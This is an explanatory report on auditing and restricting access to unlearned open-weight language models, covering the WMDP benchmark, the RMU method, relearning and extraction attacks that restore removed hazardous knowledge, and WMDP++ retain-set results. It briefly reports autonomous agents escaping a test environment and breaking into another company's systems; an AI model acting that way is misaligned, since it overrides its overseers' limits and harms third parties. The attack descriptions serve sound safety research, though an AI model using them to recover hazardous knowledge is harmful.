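# Auditing, testing and restricting access to unlearned open-weight AI models in high-risk settings

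## What an unlearned open-weight model is, and what has to be shown about it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for altering a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Researchers have proposed making open release safer by having developers use unlearning to remove dangerous or unlawfully held material before publishing a model. This requires independent audits of the removal, tests that the model kept its useful abilities, and some control over who gets access to what. All three are harder to provide for a model that nobody can recall after release.

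### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model batches of text, measures the error in its predictions (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure with a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines harmful requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to change the model's behaviour again.

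Companies that keep their weights private let people use the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a question and returns an answer from the company's own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete the file, but as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out, people who already have the weights can pass them on by other means. Mistral AI first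 released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Safety training is in the weights themselves, but users can remove it almost as easily by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

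Controlling who obtains the weights differs from controlling who uses one organisation's deployment of them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can decide which staff log in, record every query and filter the answers. Those controls may work very well, but they do not affect anyone outside the hospital who has their own copy of the weights. A developer can restrict who obtains the weights by giving them only to vetted laboratories, but that control lasts only until one of the laboratories leaks or shares them.

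### What unlearning changes

Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aim then widened to include copyright and safety.

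Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, retraining on the same data gives somewhat different weights each time. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as weights from retraining. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of test prompts does not meet that standard.

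Engineers can reduce the compute that retraining takes if they plan for it. In one scheme, they split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. To delete an item, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it. This reduction is often too small for today's largest models, and a developer who did not train that way cannot adopt the scheme later.

Approximate unlearning edits the finished model instead. Most such methods search for weights that make a weighted sum small:

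J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

Here L_r is the ordinary loss on retained data, L_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the two λ values set the balance between them. In the simplest version, L_f is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training increases errors on the forget set while keeping them low on the retain set. A larger λ_f makes forgetting more thorough but usually does more damage to performance on everything else. Some approximate methods come with a proof of how close the result is to retraining, but Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods were developed for simpler models than those that generate text and images.

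These definitions suit a list of records much better than a body of knowledge, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Researchers instead use stand-ins, typically one collection of texts or exam questions that represents what the model should lose and another that represents what it should keep. They also call these the forget set and retain set. Retraining is also a somewhat less reliable reference point for knowledge. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognisable one because he appears in people's personal photographs.

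Most of the auditing problem depends on whether the information has been removed from the weights or suppressed, meaning that it is still there but does not show in ordinary use. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, adds a middle level, at which the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery remains possible. It classifies most methods that work by adjusting the loss as suppression.

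*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested whether 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers delete information or only suppress it. The test located the internal features that corresponded to a supposedly forgotten category and amplified them while the model ran. For most of the methods, the model largely regained its ability to recognize the category. Image classifiers are far simpler than language models, so the proportion may not carry over, but the result shows that a model can fail every question about a category while its inner layers still hold the information needed to answer. A company that serves its model through an API may be able to tolerate this because it can monitor for problems and patch the model, but a company that publishes its weights gives the suppressed information to everyone who downloads them.

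### Four claims and the evidence for each

A developer who describes a model as unlearned may be claiming any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| This data no longer influences the model | Records of how the developer trained and unlearned the model; membership inference, a statistical test of whether an item was in the training data |
| This knowledge is gone from the weights | Determined attempts to recover it, above all by fine-tuning |
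| The model does not reveal it in ordinary use | Direct questions, rephrased questions, and prompts written to get round safeguards |
| Useful abilities are intact | Scores before and after unlearning on a retain set, including harmless questions close to the forgotten subject |

The claim about data is the hardest to establish from the model alone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that two datasets with nothing in common can lead to practically the same weights. Inspecting the weights therefore cannot prove that a given record was not used to train them, and the paper concludes that an audit can only establish whether the developer ran a particular procedure. Membership inference can expose a false claim, as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates, but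 a negative result is hard to interpret. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes 502 models trained to study deletions known to be real because the item had been left out of training. Many of these deletions still went undetected, and some were found only when the evaluators looked beyond the model's predictions to its internal activity.

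Unlearning a fact is different from unlearning a document, since the same fact may appear in thousands of documents. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed when the weights after unlearning give no help in guessing it. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where U(θ) is the weights after unlearning and Y is the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way had the year been 1949. Deeb and Roger estimate this by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts and checking whether other, unrelated ones return. They also explain that membership inference is the wrong tool for preventing misuse, because it estimates whether a particular document was in the training data, and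 an attacker does not care which document the model learned from.

A model's ordinary behaviour is the easiest thing to test, but it is easy to overrate as evidence of unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which merely paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models tenfold. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can also still give harmful answers about it. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had never learned about biological threats because its developers had filtered its training data. It still answered questions on the subject effectively when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper with the question.

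The same version of the model must pass the tests of both forgetting and retained usefulness, because a model wrecked by unlearning would pass any test of forgetting, and an unmodified model would pass the test of usefulness. Xu and colleagues build this into a pass rule with three conditions: what remains of the target must stay below a ceiling on every route and under every attack tested, retained usefulness must stay above a floor, and unintended change must stay below a separate ceiling. The evaluator sets all three thresholds before looking at the results. If any test is missing, the claim is unsupported, however good the other scores are.

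### Two meanings of "high-risk"

People use "high-risk" both for situations in which a model's errors could do serious harm and for subjects in which its knowledge could. Healthcare and hiring are high-risk in the first sense. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the uses for which auditing frameworks exist, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU AI Act's legal definition is closer to this first meaning. The second meaning covers fields such as dangerous biology and cyberattack, where a correct answer could do harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of exam questions for measuring this kind of hazardous knowledge.

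The two situations call for different evidence. Doctors need to know whether their hospital's model still gives sound answers about infectious disease after some of its virology has been removed, and perhaps whether a former patient's records are really gone. They have no reason to fine-tune the model to restore what its developer removed, so tests of ordinary use provide much of the evidence they need. Those tests provide very little evidence that the model can withstand someone who has the weights on a laptop and wants to recover the virology. A published model can face both situations at once, and its developer then needs both kinds of evidence.

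### What an auditor has access to

An outsider's level of access determines how much of this they can check. In the same 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to query a system and study its answers, and white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, its internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access is partial access between the two. They also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with black-box access can run exam questions and try awkward prompts, which is enough to examine ordinary behaviour and useful abilities. Testing whether knowledge has been removed from the weights requires fine-tuning, and therefore white-box access or something close to it.

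Before a model's release, the developer decides how much access to give outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced systems is often limited to black-box queries. Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers conducted the only external inquiry, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything not already public.

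Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, and one way to accommodate them is an interface through which auditors can run white-box tests, including fine-tuning, without being able to copy the weights. Deeper access also matters more for some audits than for others. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits on small classifiers and found that extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring unequal treatment of two groups. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They did not study unlearning, but the hiring audit resembles their first task, and the audit of a doubtful removal claim is probably closer to their second.

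Once a model's weights are published, everyone has white-box access, and any competent laboratory can try to recover the missing knowledge without asking permission. But publishing the weights does not by itself provide the training data, the record of the unlearning procedure or the model as it was before unlearning. Without those, an outsider cannot confirm that the developer deleted what it says it deleted, or measure how much useful ability the model lost through unlearning.

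## How the WMDP authors paired unlearning with restricted access

In March 2024, Li and colleagues proposed combining unlearning with access control. A developer would remove hazardous knowledge from the version of a model that most people use, and keep a complete version for people who need that knowledge for legitimate work. They published WMDP, a benchmark for measuring hazardous knowledge, and RMU, a method for removing it. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods. Li and colleagues intended their proposal for models served through an API, and their experiment showed that people with access to the weights can undo RMU.

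### A public exam on dangerous subjects

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, paid experts about $200,000 to write and check the questions. The first release had 4,157 questions. The version that Li and colleagues later published in conference proceedings has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

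The experts worked out how an attacker in each field would proceed and wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know at each stage. In cybersecurity, for example, they traced an attack from gathering information about the target to keeping control of a hacked machine. Questions about the most dangerous facts would themselves have helped attackers, so the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. One question that TIME printed in March 2024 is about a feature of the Epstein-Barr virus that scientists often exploit when studying herpesviruses. The answer is harmless, but a model that can answer many such questions can probably also supply some of the information the experts left out.

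At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the team immediately dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two further experts examined every question in those fields for sensitive information. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the whole set against US export controls. Because the public questions were stand-ins for more dangerous knowledge, the team used the excluded questions to test privately whether removing the public material also removed that knowledge. Li and colleagues report that it did.

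A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may recall the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. GPT-4 got 82% of the biology questions right, but TIME cited research suggesting that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. The authors put more weight on low scores. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told TIME that a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe.

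That inference is reasonable for a model that was never trained on the subject, but much weaker for an unlearned model, which the developer has altered specifically so that it will score badly. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted in the same article that a low score shows that the knowledge has been removed. Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning.

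### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. When the text concerns a hazardous subject, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) corrupts the activations at an early layer, so the later layers receive little useful information.

The developer starts with two identical copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Before training, the developer chooses a layer and draws a random direction, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the training program runs a batch of forget text through the copy in training and measures how far its activations at that layer are from a fixed point in the random direction. It then runs a batch of retain text through both copies and measures how far apart their activations are.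 Finally, it adjusts the weights of the copy in training to make a weighted sum of the two distances smaller:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average over forget tokens t of ‖M(t) − c u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens t of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the list of activations for token t in the copy being trained, and M₀(t) is the corresponding list in the frozen copy. The random direction u is a vector of length one, c sets how far the target lies along u, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. The formula is the usual weighted sum for approximate unlearning with the forget weight fixed at 1, except that both terms measure internal activations rather than the model's answers.

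The number α sets how heavily training penalizes changes to the model's handling of retained text, so raising it protects other abilities but makes forgetting less thorough. At the first step the two copies of the model are identical, so L_retain is zero and only the forget term has an effect. The retain term begins to counteract the forget term once the updates also change how the model handles other text. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral 8x7B, all open-weight models. They changed weights in only three layers and tried runs of 150 to 500 batches, far less training than it takes to build a model.

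An earlier version of the method, CUT, pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. The authors then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. The model therefore does not come to resemble a beginner in virology. Shkabrii and colleagues show what happens instead by splitting the forget term into two parts. If z_j is the list of activations for the j-th forget token and z̄ is the average of these lists, then

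average of ‖z_j − c u‖² = ‖z̄ − c u‖² + average of ‖z_j − z̄‖²

Reducing the first part moves the average to the target, and reducing the second part makes all the tokens alike. In their example, a model should forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU sends everything to the same point, the later layers receive the same numbers for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer about both or no answer.

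This also explains why RMU models often produce nonsense on forgotten subjects. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that when the activations are close to c u, the model's scores for possible next words become more random and its confidence drops. They also find that the forget term fails to converge if c is smaller than the natural size of the activations, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and later layers.

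Li and colleagues used two kinds of forget text: the biology papers that the experts had drawn on to write questions, and passages on offensive hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They did not train on the exam questions. The retain text came from Wikipedia. They had also collected retain text on general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with unrelated material because text close to the forgotten subject restored some of that knowledge. Nothing in the formula therefore specifically protected harmless virology.

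### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. The last two columns show scores on individual MMLU subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
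| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

In 2024 this was a considerable advance. On Zephyr-7B, an older method called LLMU lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and cut the general knowledge score to 44.7%. It also reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00, whereas RMU left it at 7.10. RMU was also fairly selective between fields, leaving Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged. The authors had not targeted chemistry because, according to TIME, they thought its dangerous parts were too closely tied to the rest of the field and could do less damage.

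Unlearning also damaged knowledge of subjects close to the ones it targeted. Overall MMLU scores fell by only one or two points, but virology scores fell to about the level of guessing in two of the three models, and computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. The overall score averages dozens of subjects, so it changes little even when a model loses nearly all its knowledge of one. Researchers have since built harder retain sets to measure this damage.

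The biology scores may also be too low for ignorance alone to explain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly when shown only the answer choices. A model that could do this and guessed at the other 868 would score about 49%. That figure is rough, because choosing some of those answers may depend on knowing biology. Still, scores of 31% to 34% look more like those of a model that can no longer make sense of the text than those of one that was never trained on the subject.

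The authors also tried to recover the knowledge without changing the weights. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal activations, which did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B give a hazardous answer. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

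That second test used only one question from each field. Dang and colleagues also found that RMU makes it harder for this kind of search to find changes to the prompt that would help. The attack can therefore fail even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### A complete model for approved users

Removing hazardous knowledge also deprives people who use it for protection. An engineer who secures a hospital's network needs to know how intruders get in, and Li and colleagues accept that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They were more hopeful about biology. They thought that removing a model's knowledge of historical weapons programmes, for example, would do little harm to medicine. The virology scores suggest that RMU could not remove knowledge that selectively.

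The WMDP paper combines unlearning with structured access, which Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. People can use the model through a service, but they do not get the information needed to copy or alter it. Shevlane argues that use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, do not last long without modification controls, which stop users from retraining the system to escape those limits.

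Publishing part of a system is a poor substitute for restricting access to it. Shevlane argues that people end up with either too little information to use the software at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

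Li and colleagues proposed letting ordinary users query and fine-tune the unlearned model through an API. Approved users, such as security professionals, virologists and people who test models by attacking them, would have API access to the original model under strict guidelines. The developer would keep both sets of weights.

Shevlane had presented vetting as an alternative to removal. A developer who did not want a model used for medical diagnosis could screen its users and leave medical text in the training data. Li and colleagues wanted to combine vetting with removal. If the public version only refuses dangerous requests, one successful jailbreak exposes all the dangerous knowledge it contains, whereas jailbreaking a properly unlearned model should expose none.

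The scheme depends on deciding whom to approve. Li and colleagues call this the "Know Your Customer" problem, a term from banking, and divide it into verifying a customer's identity and verifying their intentions. Identity is easier to verify because a university or employer can confirm who works there. But a virologist whose identity has been confirmed may still have bad intentions, and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them even if they are honest. Li and colleagues do not propose a procedure for verifying either identity or intentions.

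*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which recommends similar access for cyber defenders, adds that developers need to monitor users after approving them, partly because someone may steal a user's login details.

Biology still has few systems for verifying who should get access to AI models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), neighbouring fields check institutional affiliation, but nobody has deployed such checks systematically for AI biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of any binding verification regime for model access as a current gap. Cybersecurity is further along, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for vetted professionals. However, Anthropic separates the public from these professionals with classifiers that block requests, rather than by giving the public an unlearned model.

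### What open weights leave of the proposal

Li and colleagues suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. To test this, they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget text until its loss levelled off. Its performance on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that RMU does not prevent relearning, and that malicious users can "trivially" put the information back into a model whose weights are public. The Center for AI Safety also wrote in its newsletter announcing the work, *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, that the technique "does not mitigate risks from open-source models".

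The experiment covered one field and an early version of the method, but later work supports the conclusion. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to RMU changing the activations mostly along their dominant directions, where changes are easy to reverse. The original experiment cannot show whether fine-tuning uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights or taught it again, because the authors restored the model with the same text they had used to unlearn it. Separating the two requires fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger do. For somebody who wants to misuse the model, the distinction matters only if it changes how hard the knowledge is to recover.

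Most of the proposal still works for hosted models, where the provider controls fine-tuning. The Center for AI Safety suggests letting customers fine-tune a model and then repeating the unlearning before they can use the result. Customers cannot skip that step because they never hold the weights. The provider can also close accounts or withdraw a model, but it still has to guard against theft of the weights and misuse by approved customers.

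Open release had only a small place in the original proposal. Li and colleagues suggested that unlearning could clean a model before release, so that products built on it would not *unintentionally* keep hazardous knowledge. The obvious extension is to publish the unlearned weights and offer the complete model to verified users through an API. An attacker would then have two routes to the knowledge and could take the cheaper one:

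attacker's cost = min(cost of getting approved, cost of restoring the public model)

Once it is easier to restore the public model's removed knowledge than to get approved for restricted access, stricter vetting adds work for honest applicants without adding security. They have to prove who they are and accept monitoring, while an attacker can fine-tune a copy in private. Developers who use RMU are in roughly this position, since the material it removes comes largely from published papers and public code.

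The extension also works only if the complete weights have never been public. Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B were all available in full when Li and colleagues unlearned them, so the experiments could demonstrate the technique without keeping the knowledge from anyone. Other developers' releases matter too, and Li and colleagues warned that their work would not address the risk if open models caught up with closed ones. Open models have since passed GPT-4, the closed model used for comparison, on the WMDP biology questions. GPT-4 scored 82.2%, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick.

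An openly released RMU model still helps prevent accidents and casual misuse. A company that builds a tutoring service on it is less likely to pass on hazardous knowledge by mistake, and a curious user who only types questions will mostly get wrong answers or nonsense. Stopping a determined user requires making the removed knowledge harder to restore than to obtain elsewhere.

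## What retain-set scores show and hide in the WMDP++ study

A developer who unlearns a model also has to show that it can still do useful work. Li and colleagues tested this mainly with MMLU, the general exam, but in their results the virology score fell to the level of guessing while the overall score hardly changed. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) aimed to measure this kind of damage directly. Their benchmark, WMDP++, extends WMDP with harmless questions close to the forgotten subjects and with attempts to extract the forgotten answers.

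### How an average hides a collapse

Suppose an exam covers 50 subjects with equal numbers of questions, and a model scores 60% in every one. Unlearning then cuts its score in infectious disease to 25%, the level of guessing with four options, and leaves the other 49 subjects alone. The new average is

(49 × 60 + 25) / 50 = 59.3%

The model has lost all its knowledge of infectious disease, but its overall score has dropped by only 0.7 points. That is the drop in the subject (35 points) multiplied by the subject's share of the questions (2%). In a hospital where 30% of staff questions are about infectious disease, the same loss would cut accuracy from 60% to 49.5%.

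MMLU has the same weakness. Few of its questions are about biology or computing, and even fewer are about microbiology or cybersecurity. Some researchers therefore report scores on the related subjects separately, but the WMDP++ results suggest that even those subjects are too far from the forgotten material.

### What the boundary questions found

Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sort the WMDP questions in each field into 25 categories and write four harmless questions for each category. This produced 100 "boundary questions" per field, which imitate the technical depth of the hazardous questions but cover topics such as how a molecule works, how a virus evolved or how to detect an intrusion.

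The WMDP++ study tested five unlearning methods on two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. RMU corrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. NPO makes the text to be forgotten less probable than it was under the original model, and simNPO does the same without using the original model as a reference. ELM trains the model to write about the hazardous subject as a novice would. OrthoGrad restricts the updates to directions that should have little effect on retained text.

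The table gives the percentage of correct answers in biology. "Best extraction" is the highest score that any of three published attacks achieved on the hazardous questions.

| Model and method | Hazardous, asked directly | Hazardous, best extraction | MMLU overall | School and college biology | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
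| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| simNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| simNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

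RMU on Zephyr is the clearest case of a model losing harmless expert knowledge while its general score barely changed. The general score fell from 58.7% to 57.6% and the school and college biology score fell by about three points, but the boundary score, which covers harmless expert biology, fell from 98% to 47%. Since guessing alone earns 25%, a fairer comparison is the share of the above-guessing score that survived, (after − 25) / (before − 25). By that measure, RMU kept 97% of general knowledge, 30% of boundary knowledge and 16% of hazardous knowledge.

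The results for cybersecurity were similar. ELM lowered Llama's scores by about 6 points on MMLU and 4 on the related school and college subjects, but by 59 on the boundary questions.

A high boundary score can also mean that a method did very little. In all four combinations of model and field, the method with the best boundary score also left the most correct answers to direct hazardous questions. In biology, simNPO was that method for Zephyr, which kept 67% on the boundary questions but still answered 45.6% of the hazardous ones correctly.

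### How extraction changes the rankings

Some methods that scored about the same on direct questions differed widely under extraction. On Llama in biology, RMU scored 25.0% and simNPO 26.1% on direct questions, but the best extraction attempt raised RMU to only 28.1% and simNPO to 60.1%, not far below the original model. On Zephyr, the order nearly reversed. NPO and ELM had the lowest scores on direct questions and the highest under extraction, while RMU went from the fourth-lowest score to the lowest.

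The extraction score can understate the worst case because it leaves out the answers a model gives when asked directly. Zephyr with simNPO gave more correct biology answers when asked directly (45.6%) than under any attack (41.4%). Including the direct score would not change the order here, but an auditor who reports a worst case should include it.

The result also depended on the auditor's access to the model. None of the three attacks changed the model's weights, but one required read access to them. On Llama with OrthoGrad, that attack recovered 62.5% of the biology answers, while the two that required only conversation with the model stayed near 25%, so an auditor limited to an API would have seen almost nothing wrong. There were exceptions, such as ELM on Zephyr, where a conversational attack did best.

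RMU's good extraction scores on Llama should also be read with caution because the model lost much of its general ability. Its general score fell to 40.2% after biology unlearning and to 23.0%, slightly below guessing, after cybersecurity unlearning. A model this damaged has little left to extract. The settings may have caused the damage. Diamant and colleagues set α, which they call the intervention strength, to 5. If this is the retain weight that Li and colleagues set between 350 and 1,600, training did very little to protect other knowledge. The Zephyr results are a better test of RMU because Diamant and colleagues used the model weights published by the method's original authors.

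### How far to trust the boundary scores

With 100 questions, a score of 47% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 51-point fall far exceeds that margin, but the 11-point gap between RMU and OrthoGrad on Zephyr is much less certain. Four questions per category are too few to show where in a field the damage lies.

A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions and found them relevant, correct and safe. For the biology questions, WMDP++ relied on three language models, including GPT-5.2, which had written the questions. WMDP++ argues that the cybersecurity check supports the whole procedure, but a model that writes sound cybersecurity questions may still make mistakes in biology.

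The original models' near-perfect scores are harder to explain. Llama answered all 100 biology questions correctly, although the study had requested PhD-level questions and the same model scored only 74.7% on school and college biology. Perhaps the wrong options were easy to rule out. If so, part of the fall reflects a weaker ability to eliminate wrong options, which is still damage but is different from forgetting biology. Easy questions are also poor at detecting small losses, because a model can become much less sure of an answer and still choose it. The retain set can reveal a collapse, but a small drop in score would not show that the harm was small.

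Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. The WMDP++ study also chose its settings by balancing the hazardous-knowledge score against MMLU, so the methods were not tuned to protect boundary knowledge.

Some of the damage seems avoidable. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made small language models forget particular public events, such as the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. They compared a simple retain set with a graded one that ran from facts about the shuttle to distant topics. After unlearning with a basic method called GradDiff, the model scored 45.2% on retained questions with the graded set and 23.8% with the simple one, compared with 51.1% for the original model. It also forgot more thoroughly with the graded set. The exception was RMU, which left the target facts recoverable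 with either set. Li and colleagues had found that retain text close to hazardous subjects restored some of the hazardous knowledge, so the improvement may not carry over to virology.

The same basic pattern of damage appears without the WMDP++ questions. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After unlearning with the simplest method on Llama-3.1-8B, the damage was weaker further from the forgotten passages but still reached unrelated topics. Average perplexity was 5.2 times its original level on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on unrelated topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

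### Harmless questions that fail because of a cue

A retain score also depends on what else is in the prompt. Diamant and colleagues repeated the biology boundary test with other solved boundary questions placed first. The original Zephyr scored 98% without them and 99% with them. With RMU the score fell from 47% to 25%, and with simNPO it fell from 67% to 25%. A model that always chose the same letter would also score 25% if the correct answers were evenly spread. With ELM the score rose from 28% to 93%, so the model had kept nearly all the knowledge it seemed to have lost when tested without the solved questions.

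Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU what pigment makes plants green, and it answered chlorophyll. When they put a note before the question saying that it appeared in a biosecurity risk review and that no operational instructions were needed, the model produced "This is a saaaa". The model failed in the same way on a question about which blood cells carry oxygen.

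Ling and colleagues call the ability at stake forget-adjacent utility. If U_ret is the average score on harmless questions asked normally, and U_adj is the average on harmless questions with forget-related material in the prompt, then the loss caused by the context is

Δ_adj = U_ret − U_adj

The WMDP++ study measured U_adj in three ways. The first test replaced a wrong answer option in an MMLU question with a term from the forgotten field. For example, a question about scar tissue had "SARS-CoV-2" as an option. The second put a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The third put the label "biosecurity risk" before a question on another subject, such as accounting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten training runs for the unlearned models. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with extra training against attacks.

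| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | One option replaced | After a WMDP question | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

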